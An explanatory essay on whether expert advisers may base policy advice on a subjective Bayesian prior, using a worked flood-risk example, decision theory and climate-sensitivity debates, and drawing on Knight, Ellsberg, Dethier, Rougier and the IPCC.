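# May expert policy advice rest on a chosen subjective prior?

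## What is a prior, and when does it decide the answer?

In Bayesian inference, a method of learning from data, a prior is how probable someone considers each possible answer to a question before taking a given body of evidence into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces some of the method's core ideas to a 1763 paper by the English clergyman Thomas Bayes. Analysts who advise governments use the method to estimate quantities such as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, or the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The prior hardly affects the result when data are plentiful, but it can determine most of the result when they are scarce. Two competent analysts with different priors can then reach figures ten times apart from identical records. Philosophers, economists and climate scientists disagree about what an expert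 should tell a government when this happens.

### Bayes' rule

Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. Bayes' rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of H. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(H | E), the probability of H given the evidence, is the posterior. The divisor P(E) is the average likelihood across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and it makes the posteriors add up to one. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states the rule as a requirement of rationality: someone who becomes certain of E, and learns nothing else, should adopt P(H | E) as the new probability of H. The draft textbook *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (2023) explains the rule in terms of prediction, with accounts of the world becoming more plausible if they predicted the data well and less plausible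 if they predicted them badly.

With two hypotheses, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose two engineers disagree about a dam. One starts at 9 to 1 that it is sound, the other at 1 to 9. They watch ten independent tests, and each result is twice as likely if the dam is sound than if it is not. The ten results multiply both engineers' odds by 1,024, so the first now puts soundness at 99.99% and the second at 99.1%. Statisticians say that the priors have "washed out". *Essays on Learning and Induction* shows that this holds more generally. If two people's priors assign zero probability to the same events, each is certain that their posteriors will merge as shared evidence accumulates.

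That result concerns the long run and puts no limit on how long agreement may take. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses doesn't change the odds, however much of it there is. The engineers' odds still differ by a factor of 81, as they did at the start. The first now gives about a 0.01% chance that the dam is unsound, and the second about 0.9%. For most purposes this difference hardly matters, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to move a town out of the valley.

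*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) describes the "problem of the priors" as the challenge of finding the norms that govern starting probabilities, or priors. A subjective prior expresses the judgement of a person or group, while an objective prior comes from a formal rule meant to remove that judgement.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the annual probability, p, that a river will overtop its defences. The records cover n years, and floods occurred in k of them. If p is constant and the years are independent, the likelihood is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

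A convenient prior for a quantity between 0 and 1 is the Beta distribution, a curve whose height at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The analyst chooses the two positive numbers a and b. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gives p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1), which is another Beta curve, now with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a / (a + b), so the posterior mean is:

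(a + k) / (a + b + n)

This is also the probability of a flood next year. The prior has the same effect as adding *a* + *b* imaginary years to the real record, *a* of them flood years.

The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every value of p equal weight, while Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more probability near 0 and near 1. Statisticians commonly use either one when they want to assume as little as possible. A third prior, Beta(0.1, 0.9), puts most of its probability on small values.

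| Prior | Mean before any data | After 30 flood years in 100 | After no flood years in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 30.4% | 0.98% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 30.2% | 0.50% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 29.8% | 0.10% |

The choice among these priors changes the answer by about half a percentage point when there are thirty floods on record, but by a factor of ten when there are none. This is because when k is zero, the numerator in the formula is just a, a number that the analyst chose. Even the first two priors, which have the same mean before any data, then give answers that differ by a factor of two.

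More years without a flood do not close the gap. After 1,000 such years the three figures are roughly 0.10%, 0.05% and 0.01%, all much lower, but the highest is still ten times the lowest. A single flood in the first hundred years would have greatly reduced that ratio, giving 1.96%, 1.49% and 1.09%.

Reporting an upper limit instead of an average does not remove the difficulty either. The Rule of Three, a popular shortcut, puts the approximate 95% upper limit at 3/n when no events occur in n trials, or 3% here. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, showed that only two of the common priors intended to carry no information conform to the rule, one of them the flat prior. In the flood example, the posterior 95% upper limit is about 2.9% for Beta(1, 1), 1.9% for Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 0.6% for Beta(0.1, 0.9). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in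 *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors intended to carry no information can give conflicting advice when nobody has observed an event. They add that an analyst who reports the upper limit from one of these priors to be conservative may regret it once the figure enters a later calculation. They recommend putting all the available information into the prior, which helps if there is such information, for instance from similar rivers.

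### From a probability to a recommendation

The usual bridge from probabilities to policy is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is by the decision-maker's lights. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, gives the standard formula, in which p_j is the probability that option A leads to outcome o_j and u(o_j) is the utility of that outcome:

EU(A) = Σ u(o_j) × p_j

An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

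Suppose a flood would cost $10 billion, a barrier costing $60 million a year would prevent it, and, for simplicity, utility is proportional to money. After a hundred years without a flood, the expected annual loss without the barrier is $98 million under the flat prior, about $50 million under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and about $10 million under Beta(0.1, 0.9). An analyst with the flat prior would therefore recommend building the barrier, while an analyst with either of the other priors would recommend against it, even though they all use the same records and value the damage equally.

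A conclusion is prior-dependent if it would change materially when the analyst used another defensible prior with the same evidence. Whether a change is material depends on the decision. If the barrier cost $5 million a year, all three priors would favour it, and at $200 million none would. The estimate varies tenfold whatever the barrier costs, but the recommendation varies only when the cost falls inside the disputed range.

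The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* notes that the probabilities in the standard model may measure objective risk, the decision-maker's degrees of belief, or a combination of the two. The formula doesn't include the grounds for a probability, so a 0.5% chance based on thousands of observations enters the sum in the same way as a 0.5% chance based almost entirely on a choice of a and b.

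### Risk and deep uncertainty

Economists have doubted for a century that these are the same kind of thing. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, separated three cases. With dice, anyone can calculate the chances from the set-up. A fire insurer can't do that, but can count how often buildings of a given class burn. A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases to count, and has to rely on an estimate. Knight proposed the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

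Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar line between roulette and matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. He saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability about such matters: "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had weighed each prospect by its proper probability.

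The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed measuring what Knight had thought unmeasurable by looking at the bets a person would accept. If those choices satisfy certain rules of consistency, an observer can work out the person's probability for a war as well as for a roll of a die. Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices that break the rules. One urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and a second holds exactly 50 of each. Most people whom Ellsberg questioned did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the second urn whichever colour won the prize. No probabilities fit that pattern, because preferring the second urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the first, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, yet the two chances must add up to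 one. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, not in a controlled experiment, but many thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by such choices after reconsidering them.

The urns differ in the quality of the information about them, which Ellsberg called its ambiguity. Keynes had earlier written about the "weight" of an argument, which new evidence always increases, whether it raises or lowers the probability. In the flood example, the flat prior gives 50% both with no data and after 50 flood years in 100, but only the estimate based on data has any weight.

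Deep uncertainty is the current term for cases where the evidence does not fix one probability for each outcome. It comes in degrees. Stefánsson thinks the probability of an asteroid strike can be calculated with good confidence, and distinguishes that case from those where people can only compare likelihoods and those where they know only that a catastrophe is possible. Ellsberg's other urn lies between full knowledge and ignorance. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so the chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of yellow could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Many philosophers would represent such a state with several priors at once.

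Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, disputes this account of the history. He holds that Knight's "uncertainty" simply meant subjective probability, that Knight looked forward to a scientific way of quantifying it, and that people now often invoke deep uncertainty to shut down quantification. Knight's text gives this some support, since it lists estimates as a third type of probability and allows for every gradation between the insurer's case and the manufacturer's. On both readings, some probabilities have far less evidence behind them than others.

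### Missing, conflicting and untrustworthy evidence

Ellsberg expected ambiguity where information is scanty, obviously unreliable or highly conflicting, and the flood records can illustrate each of these problems.

If the town has kept records for only five years, all without a flood, evidence is missing and the answer depends mostly on the prior. The three priors then give about 14%, 8% and 2%. Suppose instead that two archives cover the same century, one with no flood years and the other with four. An analyst who uses the flat prior gets 0.98% from the first archive and 4.9% from the second. In this case the evidence conflicts, and no choice of a and b determines which archive to believe.

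Untrustworthy evidence raises a different problem. If the only archive records no floods, but the analyst suspects that the clerk left some out, the likelihood itself is in doubt, because the chance of a blank record depends on the clerk's habits as well as on the river. The analyst can assign a probability to the clerk's negligence, but that is a further prior. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, connects such cases to a philosophical debate about higher-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probabilities one ought to hold. In a standard example, someone does a sum and then learns that they had taken a drug that impairs arithmetic. This gives them a reason to doubt their reasoning, though it is not evidence that their answer is wrong.

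This problem arises in practice in climate projections. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigned a probability of only "at least 66%" to the range containing 90% of the models' results for global temperature. The models share technical limits and some errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Experts used their judgement to decide how much to lower the probability.

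### Who chooses, and for whom

The manufacturer in Knight's example is a private decision-maker, who forms the estimate, makes the decision and stands to gain or lose by it. In public policy, different people have these roles. An expert adviser informs the decision, but a policymaker has the authority to make it, often without the training to check the statistics. The consequences fall on the public, which had no say in choosing the prior.

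Advisers on artificial intelligence already work under these conditions. Lohn (2026) writes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, that there is little empirical evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and that experts often use their best guesses to estimate the probability of one.

Suppose an adviser has correctly applied Bayes' rule to all the available evidence, and the conclusion is still prior-dependent. Whether the adviser may recommend a policy based on that conclusion is a separate question from whether the adviser may present it to the government as a scientific finding. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second.

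## Why might a prior that suits a private decision be wrong in expert advice?

In the flood example, a century of records shows no floods. A householder beside the river adopts the flat prior, puts next year's chance of a flood at 0.98%, and pays to raise her house. Her neighbour starts from another prior, gets 0.10%, and spends nothing. Neither owes the other an explanation. If the householder is also the town's flood adviser and tells the council that the chance is 0.98%, her calculation is the same, but many people would feel that something has gone wrong. They disagree about what is wrong, and how much an adviser has to give up depends on the answer.

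### Dethier's argument

Dethier puts the case against the adviser in a few sentences of a paper about the economics of climate catastrophe. Philosophers who study rational belief ask what an individual should think, so they can let the individual's own prior fill a gap in the evidence. Dethier holds that economists who advise on public policy can't do the same. The argument needs six steps, two of which the paper leaves unstated:

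1. Sometimes the evidence does not fix one probability for each outcome.
2. A private agent who simply lacks evidence may use her own subjective prior, and then has a probability for every outcome.
3. An expert should not present a conclusion that depends "overly" on a chosen subjective prior as though it were a result of scientific investigation or followed from scientific evidence.
4. (Unstated.) Where evidence is missing, a conclusion that someone reaches with a chosen prior does depend overly on it.
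5. (Unstated.) Governments treat expert advice as a report of what science has found.
6. So an adviser can't fill the gap as a private agent can, and has a problem whenever the evidence fails to fix a single probability distribution.

Step 2 covers only missing evidence. If someone has reason to distrust the evidence or their own reasoning, a prior may not settle even a private decision. Many philosophers of higher-order uncertainty want to study those cases. For the economists, the typical problem is a lack of evidence.

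Two rules could follow. Under the stronger rule, an adviser should not rest advice on a subjective prior when the evidence leaves the matter open. Under the weaker rule, she may do so, provided she doesn't say the evidence established the result.

Dethier's wording gives some support to both readings. Calling the appeal to a personal prior "unjustified" in policy advice suggests the strong reading, but the reason given in step 3 concerns only presentation. That reason doesn't count against an adviser who says that the records leave the question open and that her own judgement is about 1%. James (2006), a climate researcher, took a similar position on a blog, arguing that authors are free to show that A implies B, but that if they believe neither A nor B they ought to say so.

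Dethier would need step 5 to get from the weak reading to the strong one. If a council hears everything its expert says as science, whatever the wording, then using a prior has the same effect as misdescribing it. Whether councils do this is an empirical question, and Dethier offers no evidence on it. There is some reason to worry that they do. A paper quoted in Curry (2011), *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity*, notes that numerous authors have published precise probability distributions for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause), despite a long debate about how to present the uncertainty, and that other analysts frequently use these distributions as inputs to economic and policy studies. Caveats can easily be lost when the distributions are reused in this way.

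Even the strong reading need not rule out probabilities in expert advice. Dethier asks which probability distribution economists should use, and the paper compares two.

### What counts as depending "overly" on a prior

Dethier doesn't say how much dependence on a prior is too much. "Overly" can't mean "at all", because every posterior depends on a prior to some degree, including those of the two engineers who ended up agreeing about the dam.

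A tempting measure is the weight that the prior carries in the calculation. In the flood model, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean, a / (a + b), and the observed frequency of floods, k / n:

posterior mean = w × a / (a + b) + (1 − w) × k / n, where w = (a + b) / (a + b + n)

If a hundred years of records contain no floods, k / n is zero, and the flat prior supplies the whole of the 0.98% estimate, even though its weight w is only about 2%. A small w can therefore make the choice of prior look harmless when it ought to cause concern.

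Comparing the conclusions that different priors produce works better, but whether the priors agree depends on the conclusion. The three priors in the flood example disagree tenfold about next year's chance of a flood. Yet after a hundred years without one, each gives more than 99% probability that the annual chance is below 5%. An adviser who trusts the records and the model could report "below 5%" as a finding, but should not report the estimate of 0.98% for next year as one, even though both come from the same analysis.

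How much the tenfold disagreement matters also depends on the decision. It makes no difference to a council whose barrier would cost $5 million a year. Smith and Stern (2011) make a similar point about the chain of causes that runs from emissions through climate to human welfare. Frightening uncertainty in one link may prove critical or irrelevant once an analyst has traced a particular policy's effects down the chain. An adviser who publishes a general estimate can't always know which uncertainties will matter, because she doesn't know all the decisions that people will base on the estimate.

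The most useful reading of "overly" is therefore "prior-dependent", but we still need to know which other priors are defensible enough to count. An adviser can report almost nothing if every conceivable prior counts, since someone could always start by giving the truth a probability of zero, but she can report whatever she likes if only her own prior counts. Someone has to decide where to draw the line between these extremes, and they can't do that from evidence alone.

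### Authority to decide

One reason to place this restriction on an adviser but not on the householder is that the adviser has no authority to make the decision. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, describes a "neutral advisor ideal", held by many scientists and philosophers, on which science should stay free of moral and political values and scientists should inform decisions without making them. The ideal appeals partly because people worry about technocracy. Voters choose policymakers, and through them the values behind policy, but they don't elect scientists. If scientists' values influence their advice, those values also influence policy.

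A prior, though, is a belief about how the world is rather than a value, and the council hired an expert to get beliefs of that kind. The worry carries over to priors only because, once the council has settled what a flood and a barrier would cost, the adviser's choice of *a* and *b* can determine whether the town should build.

Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, argue that when an unelected person's moral judgements affect a decision without changing the policymaker's own moral views, procedural justice requires that the policymaker have a workable way to refuse this influence. A campaigner who argues for a policy meets this requirement, because the policymaker can disregard the argument. A scientist whose moral views affect whether she calls a pollutant toxic does not, because the policymaker could escape those views only by ignoring the science too. Blessenohl and Sarikaya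 apply the requirement only to moral judgements, but it seems to fit priors as well. A council that is told only "0.98%" can't accept the hundred years of records while rejecting the flat prior, because the adviser has combined them in one number.

In *Is scientific climate policy advice paradoxical and undemocratic?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz defends two climate scientists, James Hansen and Stephen Schneider, against the charge that calling for action in the name of science is undemocratic. He says a recommendation needs a factual premise about the consequences of each option and a moral premise about which consequences are better. Scientists may argue from both, as long as it is clear that they are relying on a moral premise. But citizens, he argues, can't deliberate rationally or decide democratically without a clear, unbiased and "well-justified" understanding of what their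 actions will cause. A figure whose size is mostly due to the choice of prior doesn't obviously provide that understanding.

Betz concluded in 2007 that knowledge of climate sensitivity was so limited that assigning exact, unconditional probabilities to its possible values was highly problematic. He held that policy should rest on the range of possible futures instead of on probable ones. This comes close to the strong reading, at least for climate sensitivity.

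An adviser can avoid giving an exact, unconditional probability by saying that *if* the council starts from the flat prior, *then* it should put the chance of a flood at 0.98%. This conditional statement is true whatever anyone thinks of the prior, but it may be of little use. Rougier and Crucifix (2012), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, complain about climate scientists who offer probabilities "assuming that the simulator is correct". They ask what hope the policymaker has if the scientist is not prepared to assess the simulator's limitations. A council could make the same complaint if it asked about a river and was left to judge a Beta distribution for itself.

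The argument from authority therefore supports the council's right to see the adviser's prior and overrule it, but not a preference for an adviser who has no view of her own. A council that knowingly adopts her prior has still made the decision itself.

### Justifying a probability to someone else

A private agent doesn't have to defend her prior to anyone, but an adviser asks other people to act on hers. The statistician Jonathan Rougier, who has developed this idea furthest, does not oppose subjective probability. In *Probabilistic Inference for Future Climate Using an Ensemble of Climate Model Evaluations*, he says there is no such thing as "the" probability of a climate event, only particular people's probabilities, each a summary of what that person knows.

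Rougier thinks scientists resist this because "subjective" has two meanings. It can mean "coming from prejudice or emotion", which is a fault in a scientist, or "belonging to someone's mind", which is true of all uncertainty. A probability can be subjective in the second sense and still be disinterested. Rougier gives the example of a scientist who thinks people are neglecting some future catastrophe and may be tempted to overstate its probability to get their attention. A scientist who did so would not be disinterested, and could not defend the overstatement by saying that all probabilities are personal.

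On this account, both what the scientist thinks and how far the scientist can justify it matter to a policymaker. Rougier calls a statement *valid* if it obeys the rules of probability, and *authoritative* if the scientist is also prepared to defend the prior as a reasonable summary of his or her judgements. A scientist may say "I know very little about this quantity", but saying it too often casts doubt on his or her expertise.

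This requirement is weaker than Dethier's. Rougier asks the scientist to show that the prior fairly states what he or she believes, while Dethier is concerned with whether the evidence determined the conclusion. An adviser could satisfy Rougier by defending Beta(0.1, 0.9) to the council as an honest summary of long experience with rivers. She would still mislead the council if she said that the town's records had established the resulting 0.10%.

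Rougier's analysis also shows that the strong reading, which bans personal judgement in priors, would leave advisers with very few probabilities to report about the future climate. To forecast the climate from past observations, a scientist needs P(F | H), the probability of each possible future climate F given the historical climate H. Abundant data can determine H and make the prior for H unimportant, but they do not supply P(F | H). The scientist has to specify it, usually by combining a climate model with a judgement about how far the model departs from reality. Rougier argues that anyone who claims to have made a probabilistic forecast without this step has either specified P(F | H) without saying so or broken the rules of probability.

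Rougier and the climate scientist Michel Crucifix later asked for a justification of the choice of expert rather than of the prior. In their account, a "risk manager" selects a policy on behalf of stakeholders, who appoint an auditor she must satisfy. Her expert is someone whose judgements she accepts as her own. She must show the auditor that she chose the expert and obtained the expert's probabilities properly, but she doesn't have to prove that the expert's prior is correct.

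Rougier and Crucifix even hold that advice is worth having because of the personal judgement in it. They say a risk manager should treat a figure as worthless if the scientist offers it only "according to the recent IPCC report", because the scientist has not personally committed to it. They suggest asking anyone who offers a probability whether they would bet on it. This is harsh on the IPCC, whose reports go through a long public review, but it exposes a weakness in the strong reading, because an adviser who keeps all her own judgement out of her advice may be using someone else's to avoid committing herself.

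The same essay gives a reason to distrust undisclosed priors. Honest experts may give ranges too wide to help anyone choose between policies, and may then lose the job to rivals who advertise narrower ranges as a sign of superior expertise. If clients reward confidence and can't see where it comes from, advisers have an incentive to choose priors that produce it.

### The client whose prior is unknown

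When the householder analyses the flood records for herself, she is both statistician and decision-maker. When an expert advises her, these roles belong to different people, who may have different priors. *Bayesian Statisticians and Remote Clients* (Hildreth, 1963) models a decision-maker who wants to combine an observation with her own prior by Bayes' rule, but has difficulty exchanging information with the statistician who analyses the observation. Hildreth lists the "parcels of information" that the statistician might send her.

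Suppose the engineer who started at 9 to 1 in the dam's favour gives the council only a final probability, 99.99%. A councillor who started at 1 to 9 can't tell how much of that confidence came from the tests. If she also learns the engineer's starting odds, she can divide the final odds of 9,216 to 1 by 9 to find that the tests multiplied the odds by 1,024. Multiplying her own starting odds by 1,024 gives about 114 to 1, or 99.1%.

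Sharing a prior can also cause trouble. Another councillor also began at 9 to 1, based on the same old inspection reports that the engineer had read. If this councillor mistakes the engineer's 9,216 for the strength of the tests alone and multiplies it by 9, the result is 82,944 to 1, which counts the old reports twice.

So an adviser who doesn't know the client's prior should send the likelihood, or send both her prior and her posterior so that the client can work out the likelihood. In the flood example the likelihood is (1 − p)^100, the probability of a hundred years without a flood for each value of p, and any councillor with a prior for p can multiply that prior by it. This problem doesn't arise in private decisions. It is perhaps the least controversial reason for treating advisers differently, because it doesn't depend on a theory of democracy or on suspicion of subjective probability.

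However, it supports only the weak reading, because the adviser can report her own posterior too. In practice, few councillors have a prior for p, and those who do may have given it less thought than the adviser gave hers. Isaac (2013) proposes a kind of compromise, in which the models that inform policy debates combine objective features, which represent the world, with subjective features, which represent the policymaker. Someone would then have to find out what the policymaker believes, and the policymaker's prior may still be poorly informed.

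### Convincing others, and not being proved wrong

Economists have formalized the difference between the householder and the adviser. Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler (2010) distinguished two kinds of rational choice, and *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) restates their theory. A preference is *objectively rational* if the person who holds it can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that it is wrong.

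To make this precise, let C be a set of probability distributions, for example one from each member of a panel of experts, and let EU_P(f) be the expected utility of policy f under distribution P. Objective rationality requires unanimity:

f is objectively at least as good as g if EU_P(f) ≥ EU_P(g) for every P in C

The posteriors from all three flood priors support building the barrier if it costs $5 million a year and not building it if it costs $200 million, so in those cases the adviser can convince anyone who holds one of these priors. At $60 million, the better choice depends on the prior, so neither choice is objectively rational.

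The council still has to choose. Gilboa and colleagues completed the ranking by imposing two conditions. *Consistency* means that whatever is objectively rational is also subjectively rational. *Default to certainty* means that the decision-maker takes a certain option over an uncertain one unless every distribution ranks the uncertain one at least as high. Together they lead to the maxmin rule, under which she judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across C. The barrier costs $60 million whatever the river does, and the highest estimate of the loss without it is $98 million, so by this rule the council should build it.

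This rule is cautious, but its advice still depends on which priors are chosen. The council would build at any cost up to $98 million, a limit that comes entirely from the flat prior. Adding Beta(2, 2) to the set raises the limit to about $192 million. Subjective rationality in the ordinary sense also doesn't require so much caution. A householder who uses only Beta(0.1, 0.9) still satisfies consistency, since any ranking that holds under all three priors holds under that one. She breaks default to certainty, but her neighbours could hardly prove to her that she must accept that principle.

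Bastianello and colleagues show that a panel following this rule may make a choice today that it regrets when information it expected arrives tomorrow. They fix this by adding distributions to the set, which makes unanimity rarer. They also note that a panel could avoid both disagreement and regret by following a single expert, but that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best one. One of their examples is March 2020, when there was little data on how many people had the coronavirus, and epidemiologists could reasonably disagree about how likely a very large outbreak in Europe was.

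In these terms, Dethier argues that a private agent needs only subjective rationality. An adviser who presents a recommendation as what the science shows, however, is claiming that she could convince any reasonable person of it, and she couldn't if the recommendation depends on the choice of prior. This fits the weak reading well, since the adviser may still tell the council to build the $60 million barrier, so long as she offers this as a choice that nobody can prove wrong. But the formalism doesn't determine which distributions belong in C, and a panel's unanimous opinion will convince outsiders only if the panel includes priors like theirs.

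### Is science for policy a different enterprise?

Some defenders of subjective advice think that this line of criticism holds advisers to the standards of the wrong profession. The IPCC's *Building Experience with Subjective Methods In a "Science for Policy" Assessment*, a section of its Third Assessment Report of 2001, takes this view. It notes that some analysts want to avoid quantitative estimates until empirical information is available, because science rests on empirical testing and not on subjective judgement. It accepts this as a description of what science strives for, but calls "science for policy" a different enterprise, in which policymakers need expert judgement at a particular time, on the information available then, even if the judgement is considerably subjective.

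They support this with cases where waiting for an objective method would mean waiting indefinitely. Scientists can measure weight or length objectively, but they have no objective way to assess in advance the probability that human emissions will cause the North Atlantic circulation to collapse. No suitable data set exists, and nobody fully understands the underlying science. Cost-benefit analysis still needs a probability. Other methods depend less on subjective probabilities, but almost all of them require some subjective judgement.

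If this is right, the strong reading fails, because under it advisers would say nothing when policymakers most need them. Cooke's objection that people invoke deep uncertainty to stop quantification also applies. The weak reading still holds, and the IPCC authors insist on something very similar. They want assessments to state subjective judgements explicitly, so that the media and policymakers are less likely to confuse them with well-established ones.

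If science for policy really is a different enterprise from science, its products shouldn't carry the authority of science. But it keeps the word "science" in its name, and the same people often do both jobs under the same letterhead. A minister who reads an assessment may not see a distinction that is clear to the experts who wrote it.

Risbey, writing in the same year as Betz, also defended subjective elements in advice, and the disagreement has continued. *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* sets out two positions. The first is that available theory and evidence basically rule out probability distributions for representing uncertainty about future climate. The second is that scientists may provide them if they rest on appropriate expert judgement and everyone recognises the risks. The paper favours the first position, so the strong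 reading still has supporters, but the paper's argument rests on the state of climate science and would not automatically apply to rivers or dams.

### When the expert's prior contains knowledge

A prior is sometimes an arbitrary choice of *a* and *b*, as the flood example may suggest, but it may also reflect a hydrologist's decades of work on rivers. An adviser who left out such a prior would be withholding what she knows.

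Suppose the hydrologist has records from several similar rivers, totaling 500 years, 5 of which had floods. If she judges that the town's river has the same annual chance of flooding as these rivers, she can use Beta(5, 495) as her prior. After the town's hundred years without a flood, her posterior mean is 5 / 600, or about 0.83%. The years this prior adds to the town's record were actually observed, though on other rivers. The council can check the records, and another hydrologist can dispute whether the rivers are similar enough.

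This is a strong objection to banning priors, because a ban would discard useful information along with guesses. It counts less against the weak reading, which lets the hydrologist use her prior but not attribute its contents to the town's own records. It also suggests that "subjective prior" covers both a summary of knowledge that the adviser could spell out if asked and a number she picked because the formula required one. Only the second kind is as arbitrary as critics fear.

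Much expert knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced engineer may be right to distrust a dam without being able to say why, and a council can't easily tell this from prejudice. Rougier and Crucifix would have the council choose its expert carefully and then accept the judgement. That seems reasonable if the council can examine the engineer's record of such judgements. It is much less reassuring if nobody has ever seen an event of the kind in question, because then the council has no comparable record to examine.

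### Advice that aims at accurate beliefs

Blessenohl and Sarikaya defend a view that could challenge even the weak reading. They argue that scientists who advise policymakers in a democracy should say whatever they expect to make the policymaker's degrees of belief most accurate. They favour this moral rule, *Accuracy*, over two others. Under *Precision*, scientists should say only what they have high confidence in, and under *Policy*, they should say whatever they expect to have the best consequences for policy.

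A common way to measure inaccuracy is the squared distance from the truth. If a policymaker believes to degree c that a pollutant is toxic, her inaccuracy is (1 − c)² if it is toxic and c² if it isn't. The scientist doesn't know which is the case, and believes to degree q that it is toxic, so she expects the policymaker's inaccuracy to be:

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The scientist can't change q(1 − q) by talking, and the remaining term is smallest when c equals q. A scientist who follows Accuracy therefore tries to bring the policymaker's belief as close as possible to her own. If she is 70% confident that the pollutant is toxic, she should say whatever will move the policymaker to 70%, even if that is a simplified claim she isn't highly confident in.

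The scientist's own belief includes her prior, so on this view she has no reason to keep her prior out of her advice. The strong reading is incompatible with Accuracy, because an adviser who withheld her prior-based judgement would, by her own assessment, leave the policymaker's beliefs less accurate than they could be.

The weak reading may face a problem too. Suppose the flood adviser believes that the chance of a flood is 0.98%, and knows that the council will accept this figure only if she calls it a scientific finding. If only the council's belief about the chance of a flood mattered, Accuracy would require her to call it one. Blessenohl and Sarikaya recognise the general problem that their rule seems to require lying whenever a lie would make the policymaker's beliefs more accurate.

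The weak reading can be defended from within their theory. Accuracy covers all the factual questions relevant to the conversation, weighted by their relevance. Whether the town's records support 0.98%, or merely allow it, is a factual question, and the council has good reason to care about it because the answer affects whether it should pay for a study of old flood deposits, ask another expert, or put off an expensive barrier until it knows more. An adviser who presents her prior as a finding makes the council more accurate about the flood, as she sees it, but less accurate about the evidence. This defence would fail for a council with no interest in the evidence, and the objection to misleading it would have to come from the ordinary duty not to deceive.

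Aiming for accuracy also doesn't settle disagreements between advisers, because each measures expected accuracy by her own beliefs. Under the rule, an adviser with the flat prior should try to move the council towards 0.98%, and a colleague with Beta(0.1, 0.9) should try to move it towards 0.10%. A council that hears only one of them will probably never learn of the other estimate unless the adviser mentions that a different prior would have given a different answer.

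## How far can the choice of prior move an estimate of climate sensitivity?

Climate scientists have argued since the mid-2000s about which prior to use for climate sensitivity (S), the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council put S between 1.5 and 4.5°C, without saying how likely the true value was to lie in that range. In the 2000s, some published estimates had a 95% upper limit near 4°C and others had one above 11°C. Much of the difference came from the priors, including some that analysts intended to be neutral.

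### Two ways to have no preference

A doubling of carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 extra watts of heat per square metre, and the planet warms until it sends that much more heat to space. The feedback parameter, λ, is the extra heat it sends per degree of warming. Scientists often write λ as a negative number, so |λ| here stands for its size:

S = 4 / |λ|

The planet has to warm by 2°C if it sheds 2 more watts for each degree, but by 8°C if it sheds only half a watt more.

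Suppose an analyst is sure only that |λ| lies between 0.2 and 10, which means that S lies between 0.4 and 20°C. To avoid favouring any value, she could spread her probability evenly over S or evenly over |λ|. Each seems a natural way of having no preference, but they disagree badly:

| Prior probability that S is | Flat prior on S | Flat prior on the size of λ |
|---|---|---|
| below 2°C | 8% | 82% |
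| between 2 and 6°C | 20% | 14% |
| above 6°C | 71% | 5% |

Values of S from 6 to 20°C cover 14 of the 19.6 degrees in the range. The same values cover less than half a unit of the 9.8-unit range in |λ|, from 0.67 down to 0.2. A flat prior on |λ| makes the probability density of S proportional to 1/S², so S = 10 has a quarter of the density of S = 5.

An analyst who puts a flat prior on S starts out believing that warming above 6°C is almost nine times as probable as warming below 2°C. If she puts the flat prior on |λ| instead, she starts out believing that warming below 2°C is 17 times as probable as warming above 6°C. Both are strong opinions, and having no idea what the sensitivity is gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

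The limits of the range matter too. If she decides that S can't exceed 10°C, the flat prior on S puts 42% of its probability above 6°C instead of 71%. She may have picked that limit for convenience.

### A demonstration and a proposed rule

Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, concluded that any probabilistic estimate of S depends critically on the investigators' subjective prior assumptions as well as on the climate record.

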